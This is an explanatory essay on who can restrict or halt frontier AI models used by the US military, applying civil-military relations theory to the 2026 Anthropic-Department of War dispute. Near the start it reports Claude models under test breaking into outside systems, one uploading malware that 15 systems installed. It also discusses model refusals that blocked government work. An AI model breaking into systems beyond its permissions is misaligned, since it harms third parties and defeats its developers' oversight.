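# Whether technical safety authority survives once frontier AI is part of the military

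## What technical safety authority is and how frontier AI reaches the military

Technical safety authority is the recognised power of people with technical knowledge to restrict, halt or refuse to certify a system because it is unsafe. The US Navy and NASA gave their engineers this authority in part because of fatal accidents. It is harder to assign for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, because a private company builds the model, other companies install it, and soldiers come to depend on it. It is not obvious which of them could stop the model if it proved dangerous.

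The United States has the fullest record so far. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 1, 2026, eight companies will put their AI on classified military networks for "lawful operational use". They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (The Department of War is the Department of Defense, which the administration renamed in September 2025; "the Department" below means either.) The networks are labeled Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) describes Level 6 as covering information up to the secret level, and Level 7 is above it. By the time of the press release, more than 1.3 million of the Department's personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, which was five months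 old. The terms of the eight agreements are mostly unknown. US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defense secretary in July that the Department had told Congress and the public almost nothing about them beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

A model that has passed its tests may still need to be halted. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases where Claude models under test broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The company's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

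### Five powers

In the US Navy, technical authority means the power to set, oversee and approve technical standards, tools and processes, together with the duty to answer for them, according to *NAVSEA Technical Authority and the CAD/PAD Technical Warrant Holder* (Burchett, 2022). Burchett is a Navy engineer who holds that authority over the explosive devices in ejection seats and similar equipment. The Navy keeps it separate from programmatic authority, the control over cost, schedule and performance that belongs mainly to program managers, so that the person under pressure to deliver does not also rule on the standards. NASA has a similar division, which it adopted on the recommendation of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*.

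Unlike the Navy's term, technical safety authority covers only safety, and it includes the power to stop a system already in service. It combines five powers, and an office can easily hold one without the next.

The weakest form of technical safety authority is the power to advise. An adviser can warn the decision-maker, who may ignore the warning. NASA has extended this power about as far as possible. NASA (2023) explains in a training presentation that an engineer can raise a formal dissent level by level to the agency's Administrator, who still makes the decision.

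A certifier decides whether to declare that a system meets a standard. Refusing to certify a system has practical effect only where another rule forbids people to use uncertified systems. The Department of Defense has such a rule for its computer systems. *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) allows the Department's components to operate only systems that hold a current "authorization to operate", a signed decision by a senior official that the risk is acceptable.

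The power to restrict lets a system run, but only within limits. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, the technical authorities approve any waiver of the requirements in their charge, while the program manager stays responsible for the safe conduct of the program. Older guidance in NASA's *Waiver FAQs* gave a manager who was refused relief from a requirement only three options: accept the ruling, take the dispute to a higher level or drop the request.

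Halting means stopping a system that people already use. The Department's authorizing officials have this power on paper, since they may revoke an authorization "at any time if risk conditions or concerns so warrant".

The power to keep a system halted against a commander's wishes is much rarer. It requires that nobody can restart the system by overruling, replacing or going around the person who stopped it. The U.S. Code's provision on Navy shipbuilding partly protects against replacement. If the Secretary removes one of the Navy's Senior Technical Authorities against that person's will, the Secretary must give Congress the reasons in writing within 15 days. This makes removal politically harder, although the same provision lets the Secretary reassign such an official for "mission needs". By contrast, under the Department's rules for computer systems, a receiving organisation may not refuse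 to deploy an enterprise-wide system once the Department's top risk committee has accepted the risk on behalf of everyone.

People who argue about AI in the military often confuse these powers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the military use of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which would be a power to overrule commanders. He ordered a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from national security systems. That August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held the designation unlawful. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions apart from its usage policies, through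 which the company claimed a power to restrict how Claude is used.

### Formal and practical authority, reliability and use

Formal authority is the right to decide under a law, order or contract. Practical authority is the ability to make a decision take effect, with or without that right. For example, the policy that governed the Department's use of Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so Anthropic had formal authority over both. But according to the U.S. District Court, the company had no technical means to enforce the policy and could not directly see how the Department used the model. A breach could have gone on for months without Anthropic learning of it.

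A second distinction is between reliability limits, which exist because a system may not work as intended, and use limits, which would stand even if it worked perfectly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example of each in emails to the Department. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Better test results would in principle remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic's main worry was that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring of Americans that existing law "was not written to address", a problem that a more accurate model would make worse.

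A single restriction can involve both kinds. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. The distinction still matters for who should decide. An engineer who says a model fails too often is speaking from technical knowledge, but one who says the government should not do something lawful is making a political judgement, and elected officials can fairly reply that such judgements are theirs to make.

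### Where a limit can sit

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, and further training shapes how it answers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on chosen examples that changes the model's weights. Developers use it to make a model more helpful in a particular field or to teach it to refuse certain requests. These refusals remain in the model wherever its weights are copied. However, models do not always behave as their developers intended, and someone with the weights and the skill can fine-tune the refusals away.

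Safety filters are separate programs, often classifiers, that inspect a model's inputs and outputs and may block them. They don't change the model's weights, and they work only while somebody runs them. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene during a conversation. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

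A usage policy is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the model. It is easy to write and change, but it works only if the customer acts in good faith or someone notices a breach.

Limits inside the product can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to enable uses that fitted the agency's mission. Military officials worry about similar refusals in wartime. A usage policy may have other faults, but it cannot cause a refusal in the middle of an operation.

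### From the laboratory to the command

Before a sale, the developer can train in refusals, attach filters, write terms or decline to sell. How much of this control survives the sale depends on how the model is delivered. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company offers its models to the Department only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters there, and has security-cleared engineers working with the government. That would let OpenAI restrict its model while the military is using it, though this is the company's own account, and it has published only extracts of the contract. On the Department's systems, Anthropic only provided the model, either to the Department or to a prime contractor, so its practical power to refuse was greatest before the handover.

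The cloud provider comes next, supplying the data centres and secure computing on which the model runs. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud companies and the Department conduct security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic does not supervise. A provider that disliked the results could refuse to host the model, but it has a commercial interest in hosting it, and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all have their own agreements with the Department.

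The integrator is a contractor, such as Palantir, that builds a model into a larger military system. It decides which model handles which task, what data the model receives and what the user sees. It may also sign the developer's usage policy. For example, Claude reached the Department through partner platforms, and those partners agreed to the terms. An integrator can say no by leaving a model out or switching off a function. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of how the Department approves software, finds that system contractors generally have an incentive to deliver the features in their contracts, while expensive security improvements earn them less notice.

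Before the system goes live, it needs an authorization to operate. This is the first point at which a government official has formal power to refuse. The authorizing official must be a government employee. Outside firms may assess the risk, but they may not accept it on the government's behalf. On paper, this is the strongest veto on the path, because the official can certify the system, restrict it by attaching conditions to the authorization, or halt it.

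In practice it is weaker. The framework deals with cybersecurity, and the Department uses separate rules to test how well a system performs its function, so a model that resists hackers but misreads satellite images could satisfy the authorizing official. The Department's instruction also recommends choosing these officials from the senior leadership of the organisations that own the mission. This makes them accountable for the trade-off but places them close to the people who want the system. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, and Carroll describes "authorizing official shopping", in which programs look for any official who will take them on and have reason to favour the least demanding. Software that runs on an already approved platform, such as Palantir's Foundry, can inherit more than 80 percent of its required security controls, so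 the official examines only the rest from scratch.

Pressure from senior leaders has also grown. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth listed authorizations, testing and certification among the areas where the Department must remove "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also ordered AI service contracts to include "any lawful use" language, also known as "all lawful uses", under which only the law, not company policy, limits how the military uses a model.

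The path ends with the operational command, the commanders and staffs who use the system to carry out missions. The system now contains a fielded model, one that runs on military networks in operational use. A commander has the simplest way to refuse the model, which is to ignore its output or tell the staff to stop using it, but might not do so. Carroll argues that units suffer far more often from slow networks, software failures and security restrictions than from a targeted cyberattack, and so want a system that works and see security requirements that slow it down as a hindrance. The command is the first to see the model's errors, if it recognises them as errors, and has the most to lose that day from switching the model off.

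Civilian leaders, Congress and the courts stand outside this path and can reach into it at any point, usually more slowly. Four views compete over where among all these people the power to restrict or halt should lie, or will end up:

- Only the military chain of command, under elected civilian leaders, may restrict or halt a model in military use, because nobody else answers to the public for the conduct of war.
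- Developers should keep limits of their own, because they know best how their models fail and the law has not caught up with what the models make possible.
- An independent safety body inside the military can hold the power to say no, as the Navy's engineers have done, if it has its own staff and its own line to the top.
- Operational commands will in time take over any safety authority, whoever holds it on paper, because they control the system in use and bear the cost of every halt.

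## What civil-military relations theory says about experts and commanders

Civil-military relations is the academic study of how a country's public, government and armed forces deal with one another. In *Right or Wrong?*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2025) describes its central problem as how to have a military strong enough to protect society yet obedient enough not to threaten it. Most of the field's theorists had presidents and generals in mind rather than engineers. But they disagree about when civilians should leave a decision to people with special knowledge and about what makes armed people obey, and technical safety authority depends on both.

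### Huntington: autonomy in exchange for obedience

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) is still the usual starting point. Huntington compared two ways civilians can control a military. Under subjective control, they make the military resemble society, or more often the party or class in power, so that officers obey because they share its outlook. Under objective control, civilians decide policy and grand strategy but give officers autonomy over operations and tactics, and the officers in return stay out of politics. Huntington preferred objective control and expected it to make the military more obedient and better at fighting. He wrote that a professional officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that holds legitimate authority (quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*).

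Huntington reserved this autonomy for professions, which he defined by their expertise, a duty to society, and a shared identity with its own standards. A Navy engineer who holds technical authority arguably meets all three conditions. An AI company's engineer may have only the expertise, and answers to an employer with commercial interests. Civilians could still offer a version of Huntington's bargain, in which engineers control technical standards and keep quiet about policy, but this would protect only limits based on the AI's reliability, not limits on what the military may use it for.

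Critics have attacked Huntington's history as well as his logic. A commentary from the Ashbrook Center (2007) objects that the theory does not fit Cold War evidence, that the American military of the late nineteenth century was less isolated than Huntington claimed, and that the line between the two spheres is unclear. It adds that many officers have read the book as giving them a right to insist that civilians follow their advice. A critic in Small Wars Journal blames the separate spheres for American failures in counterinsurgency, where officers who had learned to avoid anything political had to connect tactical gains to political ends.

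For AI, the unclear line matters most. Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn write in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), a National Defense University reading for new generals and admirals, that the line lies "where civilian leaders say it is at any given time". It can move with the threat, the technology or the president's personal interests. Suppose a model that helps to pick targets is wrong in 2 percent of cases. Measuring that error rate is technical work, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a policy choice, and an engineer who refuses to certify the model has in effect made that choice.

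Huntington's defenders can reply that he never made military autonomy absolute, and that he described an ideal, which isn't refuted because American practice fell short of it. But this leaves much of his explanation undefended, because the United States prevailed in the Cold War even though, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that its civilian leaders had not adopted the kind of control Huntington thought crucial to winning it. Civilians may also decline the bargain. *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak, 2020) finds that the Canadian armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963, while political leaders have largely paid little attention.

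### Janowitz and Cohen: against separate spheres

The sociologist Morris Janowitz replied to Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought modern weapons and management were bringing military and civilian work closer together, so an isolated officer corps was neither likely nor desirable. He described the military manager and the military technologist, whose skills had close civilian counterparts, alongside the traditional "heroic leader". He also expected the military's purpose to change. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes his definition of a "constabulary force", which is "continuously prepared to act, committed to the minimum use of force" and seeks workable international relations instead of victory. Officers in such a force need political judgement. They stay obedient because they remain part of the society they serve and share its values, and because civilians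 oversee them.

Janowitz leaves more room than Huntington for technical experts inside the military, since he treats technologists as part of the profession, but he says less about what happens when a technologist and a commander disagree. Feaver has long criticized Janowitz for ending up close to Huntington, because both rely on professionalism to keep officers in line. Looking back in 2025, Feaver softened this criticism, judging that he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice" and that thirty years of American experience had shown how much depends on norms and the trust they build. This partly vindicates Janowitz, but such norms take a long time to form, and the military and AI companies have had only a few years.

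Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, attacked the separate spheres from the civilian side. In *Supreme Command* (2002) he argued that the best democratic war leaders, among them Lincoln, Clemenceau and Churchill, constantly questioned and harassed their generals, although they seldom overruled them. He was rejecting what he called the "normal" theory, which holds that political leaders should set the objectives, provide the resources, choose a commander and then step back. He favored an "unequal dialogue" in which both sides speak bluntly in private but only the civilian has the final word. He thought that Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary went wrong in Vietnam by questioning too little, since they picked bombing targets but never challenged the assumptions behind the ground war.

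Cohen's reasons bear directly on technical questions. One of his examples is the wartime decision whether to make Atlantic convoys sail two knots faster. Faster convoys were safer for the ships in them but excluded slower ships, which then ran greater risks. Calculating the risks was the navy's job, but Britain's survival depended on the cargo, so Churchill had to decide which risk was acceptable. Cohen also pointed out that senior officers often disagree with each other, which leaves the civilian to choose between experts. He thought a general's fitness for war was much harder to judge than a surgeon's or an engineer's qualifications.

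That last contrast seems to favour engineers, whose competence outsiders can check more easily. It holds for a well-understood system such as an ejection seat but is weaker for frontier AI. Anthropic's checks before release, for example, gave no warning of the break-ins its models later carried out. A minister who asks AI engineers whether a model is safe may get several different answers from qualified people, as Clemenceau did when his two senior generals disagreed about defensive warfare.

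The obvious weakness in Cohen's case is that he studied successful statesmen, which leaves open how many others questioned their generals just as hard and lost. The book's timing strengthened the objection. Cohen later acknowledged, in a remark quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, that it "played a role" in shaping ideas of civil-military relations just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though he did not know how large. He maintained that the book had not been about either the Afghan or the Iraqi war as policy. His better defence is that he recommended questioning generals rather than overruling them, and that the method needs civilians with good judgement. For safety, his argument implies that a technical expert should be among the people the leader questions, but it gives the expert no power to end the discussion.

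### Feaver: monitoring and punishment

Feaver based his theory more on what civilians can see and do than on officers' character. *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of the custody of nuclear weapons, distinguishes assertive from delegative control. Civilians exercise assertive control when they intervene directly in operations or keep physical custody of the weapons, and delegative control when they set general rules and leave the rest to the military. Compared with delegative control, assertive control lowers the risk that someone uses a weapon without permission but raises the risk that the weapon will not work when the president orders its use.

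Safety limits on an AI model involve a similar trade-off, since a filter strict enough to stop every forbidden use will probably stop some permitted ones. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons are few, easy to count and unused in war since 1945, whereas staff may use a language model all day on many computers. This makes it much harder to keep physical control of every copy.

*Armed Servants* (2003) turned the argument into a general model. It treats civilians as a principal who delegates a task and the military as an agent who carries it out, as economists treat an employer and a worker. The agent "works" by doing what the principal wants and "shirks" by substituting its own preference. An officer who delays an order or leaks information to undermine it because he sincerely thinks it foolish is shirking, though this has little to do with laziness.

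The principal moves first, setting the task and choosing how closely to monitor it. Close monitoring takes staff, time and expertise, and the more of these it requires, the less closely the principal is likely to monitor. The agent, who knows more than the principal about its own conduct, then decides whether to comply. If the agent shirks, the principal may not find out. A principal who does find out must decide whether to punish, and punishment has drawbacks too, such as the loss of a capable or popular commander. The agent anticipates all of this and complies when the expected punishment, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, outweighs the gain from shirking.

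Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety office has restricted a model and a commander would gain 10 units of advantage by ignoring the restriction. The penalty is 50 units, and the commander's superiors always impose it if they detect the violation. The commander complies if the chance of detection is above 20 percent, because the expected penalty is then greater than the gain. If the superiors punish only half of the violations they detect, the chance of detection must exceed 40 percent. If they punish only one in ten, even certain detection would not deter the commander, because the expected penalty is 5 units. In an urgent battle where ignoring the restriction is worth 60 units, no amount of monitoring is enough unless the penalty also rises.

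In practice, civilian leaders punish insubordinate commanders inconsistently. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, examined two cases in which they saw little doubt that a commander had been insubordinate. One was General Douglas MacArthur's defiance of President Truman during the Korean War, for which Truman dismissed him. The other was General Colin Powell's part in defeating President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, after which Powell kept his post. A commander weighing the risk of punishment would notice that rank and political standing can matter as much as the offence.

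Others object that the model makes soldiers too calculating. *Principled Agents* (2017) keeps Feaver's framework but adds each armed service's culture, arguing that services understand their duty to civilians differently. Most officers obey most orders without estimating their chances of getting caught. Feaver's defenders can accept this, because culture changes what an agent gains from shirking. A commander who would be ashamed to ignore a safety restriction gains less than 10 from doing so, and may need little monitoring.

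Officers may also keep bargaining with civilians who can monitor them closely. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argue in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that as technology lets presidents watch operations more closely, officers who see their autonomy disappearing bargain more over the resources a president commits to a crisis. Similarly, if a safety office installed perfect logging on every model, officers might bargain over which systems count as models or how long the office may delay a mission.

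### Who decides when only one side is informed

Feaver's model explains whether people obey a decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses an economic model to explain why the person with the right to decide may have little influence over the decision itself. It distinguishes that right, called formal authority, from "real authority", which is close to practical authority but in the model comes only from information.

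A principal and an agent must choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what each is worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth less to her on average, αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests agree. An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, because on average she gains from it and she has no means of choosing better. If neither is informed, nothing happens. When the principal holds the formal right, her expected payoff is therefore

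EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her investigation.

Suppose a safety office is the principal and a military command is the agent. The command works with the model every day and is informed 90 percent of the time, while the office is informed 10 percent of the time. Let B be 100 and α be 0.6. The table shows the office's expected payoff, before the cost of investigation, when the office holds the right to decide and when the command does.

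| Who is informed | Chance | Expected value if the office decides | Expected value if the command decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Only the office | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only the command | 81% | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Neither | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 58.6 | 55.0 |

The formal right is worth 3.6 units out of nearly 59, and it matters only in the 9 percent of cases in which both sides are informed. If the office knows nothing, its legal power to decide is worth zero, because the total is 54 whoever holds the right.

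Aghion and Tirole show a drawback to investigating more, which this seems to suggest the office should do. An agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to find out which project is best, so as E rises, e tends to fall. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking simply improves behaviour. Use limits mostly resemble the embezzlement case. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans, for example, specifies the forbidden act beforehand, though people may argue about exactly what it covers. Many reliability limits differ because the safe uses of a new model may be unknown until its operators investigate them, and an office that is too quick to overrule the operators may discourage them from investigating.

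It may also discourage them from talking. In the model, a subordinate shares what he knows only if he trusts the principal's choice enough to give up his own influence. A command that is informed 90 percent of the time would share only if it expected the office's preferred option to be worth more than 90 percent as much to it as its own preferred option. Few commands would expect that of an office whose job is to impose limits.

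Overload, urgency and shared interests all push decisions further toward the informed party. An overloaded principal learns less about each decision, and she investigates urgent ones only cursorily. If the agent's interests are close enough to her own, she approves without checking at all. The Department's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release adds to both the workload and the time pressure on the officials who must authorise them.

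An uninformed decision-maker may be less weak than the model implies. The model assumes that the agent's favourite project never harms the principal, but a safety office exists for the cases in which it might. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the available projects would do real harm, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. She needs no knowledge of her own, but she must be able to verify the proof, for example through test results that her staff can reproduce. A command's assurance that the AI system has worked well so far would not be enough. She also needs inaction to be the default, which it is before deployment, because a system may not run without an authorization, but once the system is running, the default is that it keeps running.

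The model also covers stopping a project already under way. Suppose reversing the project causes a loss of 40. A principal who would gain 100 from reversing it will do so, but one who would gain only 20 will let it continue, even though she knows it was the wrong choice. As commands come to depend on an AI model, the loss from halting it grows, and an office that weighs that loss honestly will halt it less often.

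A harder objection is that practical authority does not come from information alone. The principal in this model can always reverse the agent's decision if she is willing to accept the consequences. A safety office may know exactly what is wrong with an AI system and still have no access to the computers that run it. Aghion and Tirole also concede that real authority is difficult to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can mislead, because subordinates stop making proposals they expect to be rejected.

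### The safety office between principal and agent

An office that can neither see what commanders do nor punish them has no power of its own in either theory. In Feaver's model, its chance of detecting a violation and the penalty it can impose are both zero, so a commander with anything to gain will ignore it unless restrained by habit or conscience. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it approves what informed people propose. Either power alone is of limited use. If the office can see violations but not punish them, its effect depends on whether a superior acts on its reports, and in the earlier illustration a superior who acts on fewer than one report in five deters nobody. If it can punish violations but not see them, commanders have little to fear and a reason to keep it uninformed.

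The office's place in the chain is also awkward. A primer from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, describes American democracy as a series of delegations in which the public delegates governing to the government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military. A safety office is neither the principal nor the agent in the second delegation, because it is unelected and does not carry out missions. It resembles an auditor whom the principal sends to check on the agent. *Armed Servants* allows for such bodies as a way for civilians to monitor the military through a third party, but their authority always comes from the principal.

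Feaver and Kohn argue that elected leaders have "a right to be wrong". Civilians decide because the Constitution and the voters gave them that responsibility, whether or not they decide well. On this view, a safety office may stop a commander on behalf of the president or Congress, but it may not stop the president on safety grounds. Feaver and Kohn also argue that only the president and the defense secretary may properly give the military orders. Other civilians may ask for information if one of those two has given them the task of oversight. Commanders can answer these officials with a line that Feaver and Kohn report, "I believe in civilian control, but you are the wrong civilian." A civilian safety office in this position could request information but would find it harder to halt anything, unless a law gave it that power.

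Civilian leaders' right to be wrong does not cover a model failure they do not know about, because they have not chosen to accept the risk. Feaver and Kohn themselves say that officers who hide options or information from civilians damage the process. A technical expert who makes the responsible civilian decide, and supplies the evidence, therefore strengthens civilian control, even if the civilian accepts the risk. The expert conflicts with civilian control only by insisting on a halt after an informed leader has said no.

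### Who was the disobedient agent in 2026?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department fits the principal-agent model in two incompatible ways. The Department can present the elected president as the principal and itself as his loyal agent. In this account, Anthropic is the Department's own agent, a supplier that accepted government work and then substituted its own preferences for its customer's. Hegseth's accusation that the company wanted a "veto" over operations follows from this account, as does the supply chain risk designation, which looks like a principal punishing an agent for shirking.

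Anthropic can argue that the public is the principal and the Department its agent. On this view, the public's representatives never knowingly granted the power to conduct the surveillance that worried the company, because they wrote the law before the technology existed. Anthropic can also argue more narrowly that the Department had received Claude under a usage policy, so any use that broke the policy would have been shirking on the terms of supply. The company was badly placed to monitor compliance with those terms.

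Each account has a weak point. Shirking means failing at a delegated task, but a company that openly states its terms and refuses to change them has hidden nothing and may have declined the task altogether. It is more like a worker turning down a job than an officer stalling on an order. The other account is weak because nobody appointed Anthropic to act for the public. Congress may have left the law as it is on purpose, and a company that fills the gap with its own policy is making a choice that legislators could have made.

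The model takes the identity of the principal as given, so it cannot be used to decide which account is right. Huntington saw a version of this problem in American government. He argued in his 1956 article *Civilian Control and the Constitution* that the Constitution had come to obstruct civilian control because it divides power over the military between the president and Congress, so that officers can appeal from one to the other. Aghion and Tirole are less pessimistic about organisations with several principals. Conflict among the principals can let an agent play one off against another, but it can also make a veto more likely and give each principal a reason to find out the facts instead of relying on the others. Anthropic failed to persuade the defense secretary and took its case to a federal court, which ruled in its favour but did not decide who should set the limits on a military model.

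## The view that only the chain of command may restrict or halt

Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, led its negotiations with Anthropic. In February 2026 he told reporters that no company may add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", because Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations. He called such additions "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

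People who hold this view can accept that engineers should advise commanders and that the Department's own officials should certify systems, because those officials answer to the defense secretary. They object when anyone outside the chain of command and the elected government above it has the power to restrict or halt a model in military use. Michael does want "guardrails," provided they suit military work and do not block lawful uses.

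### The democratic argument

The argument for this view is that those who control the use of force should answer to the public. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, and Congress can change the law or refuse the money, but the public does not elect an AI company's board. President Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the future of the armed forces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted both statements in its August order. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes the same argument. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that these decisions belong "in the hands of the people" and that the alternative is a "corporatocracy". Anduril sells to the Department and gains from seeming easy to work with,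 but Luckey is also arguing against power for firms like his own.

Supporters of this view also argue that a supplier who can refuse during an operation shares command of it. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that Michael imagined that "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and put troops at risk. He took this worry to Hegseth, and the Department's leaders realised how far they depended on a single supplier.

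Michael's best example is a barrage of hypersonic missiles that leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a person to aim the defences. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic would consider an exception to its terms for such a case, but wanted him to "just call me every time something happens". Anthropic has called this account "patently false". If it is accurate, Michael has a strong point, because a commander who must call a company during an attack shares command with it. He also objected that he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people would need.

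A limit that both sides agree to in writing beforehand is less intrusive. A commander can plan around it, as with the range of a missile, without having to reach anyone at the company. A rigid restriction therefore takes less from the commander's authority than a flexible one, although it does more damage if it turns out to be wrong.

Luckey replies that even a term as innocuous as a ban on targeting innocent civilians leaves open who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, so a company that enforces the term gains a say in both. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defends Anthropic, considers this the strongest version of the democratic argument. He grants that it may be a reasonable ground for the Department to end the contract and find a supplier that is easier to work with, but adds that the contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly. The company also could not shut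 down a copy of Claude already on the Department's systems. Claude could still refuse a request if Anthropic had trained it to, and the D.C. Circuit cited such refusals in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) when it upheld a separate order excluding Claude. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that decision.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, emphasises dependence. O'Neill (2026) argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to national defence and then decide when the country may use its product. Her colleague Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* to "a private veto over lawful operations" and adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk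 even if it does not intend sabotage. This is a better argument than the accusation of sabotage because it does not require bad faith by Anthropic.

### The comparison with arms makers

Some of the Department's critics accept the principle. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, opposed the threats against the company but called the Department's position "an entirely defensible principle". He points out that Raytheon does not tell the military which targets its missiles should hit, and Lockheed Martin does not choose the missions its planes fly. If every contractor could veto uses it found immoral, corporate boards would together shape military doctrine. He also recalls Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, a program to analyse drone footage with machine learning, after thousands of its employees protested. Analysts with more video than they could watch lost the help they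 had been promised, and programs that had taken months to plan had to start again.

The comparison with aircraft makers holds for choosing targets but is weaker for describing the product's limits. An aircraft maker doesn't pick missions, but it does tell pilots the speed above which the airframe may fail. Wildeford notes that Boeing tests its flight control software against known failure modes and certifies it to specific tolerances, whereas language models are probabilistic and opaque. An AI developer cannot yet provide an equally precise list of safe conditions. Its ban on a whole category of use may be a crude substitute for that list, but the customer cannot easily tell whether the ban reflects an engineering limit or a moral objection.

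Arms makers can also decline to sell, and Thayer accepts that an AI company may criticise the government and refuse its business. Luckey seems to allow companies less freedom, since he says the government should decide whom he can sell to. Hegseth went further when he warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in national emergencies, to make it supply Claude without the company's restrictions.

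But a company that never supplies a model has no share in command, so the democratic argument gives little support to compelling it to supply one. The argument does support the Department in rejecting a supplier's terms. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who joined a court brief on Anthropic's side, makes the same distinction. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he thinks the proper response was to cancel the contract and move to another vendor. That brief, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), acknowledges that Congress gave the Department "substantial power" over supply chain risks.

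### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, turn the argument into an engineering problem. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of six things when it uses AI to support decisions: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks are shared among models and human reviewers, which version of a model runs, what the system refuses to do, what it logs, and who gives final approval. By their definition, a military can have a person approve every action and still lack sovereignty if a supplier has already decided which options that person sees.

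They describe five ways in which a supplier can come to shape military decisions without any formal power of command:

- It can build refusals into the model or write restrictions into the terms of service.
- It can update the model or its filters. Even an improvement may change which requests the model accepts and what mistakes it makes.
- It can suspend, narrow, delay or reprice access, and the mere possibility gives it bargaining power over a customer who has built routines around its model.
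- It may be the only party that can explain why the model refused a request or altered an answer.
- Staff may get used to what the model will and will not do, until the supplier's policy has become the institution's habit.

None of these requires ill will. Ordinary commercial decisions are enough.

Their remedy is a layer of state-owned software between the models and the people who act. A request enters with a record of where its data came from. One or more commercial models analyse it and return their results in a common format, so the rest of the system does not depend on one supplier's quirks. The state's software then applies its own restrictions, sends difficult cases to reviewers and switches to another model if necessary. Only an authorised person can turn the result into an operational decision. The system logs the model, its version, the prompts and any human intervention so investigators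 can later reconstruct what happened.

Wei and Shu also want the customer to be able to keep running one version of a model for as long as it chooses, and to return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble. They want plans for working with less capable tools when no suitable model is available. They propose that buyers apply a "sovereignty test" of whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

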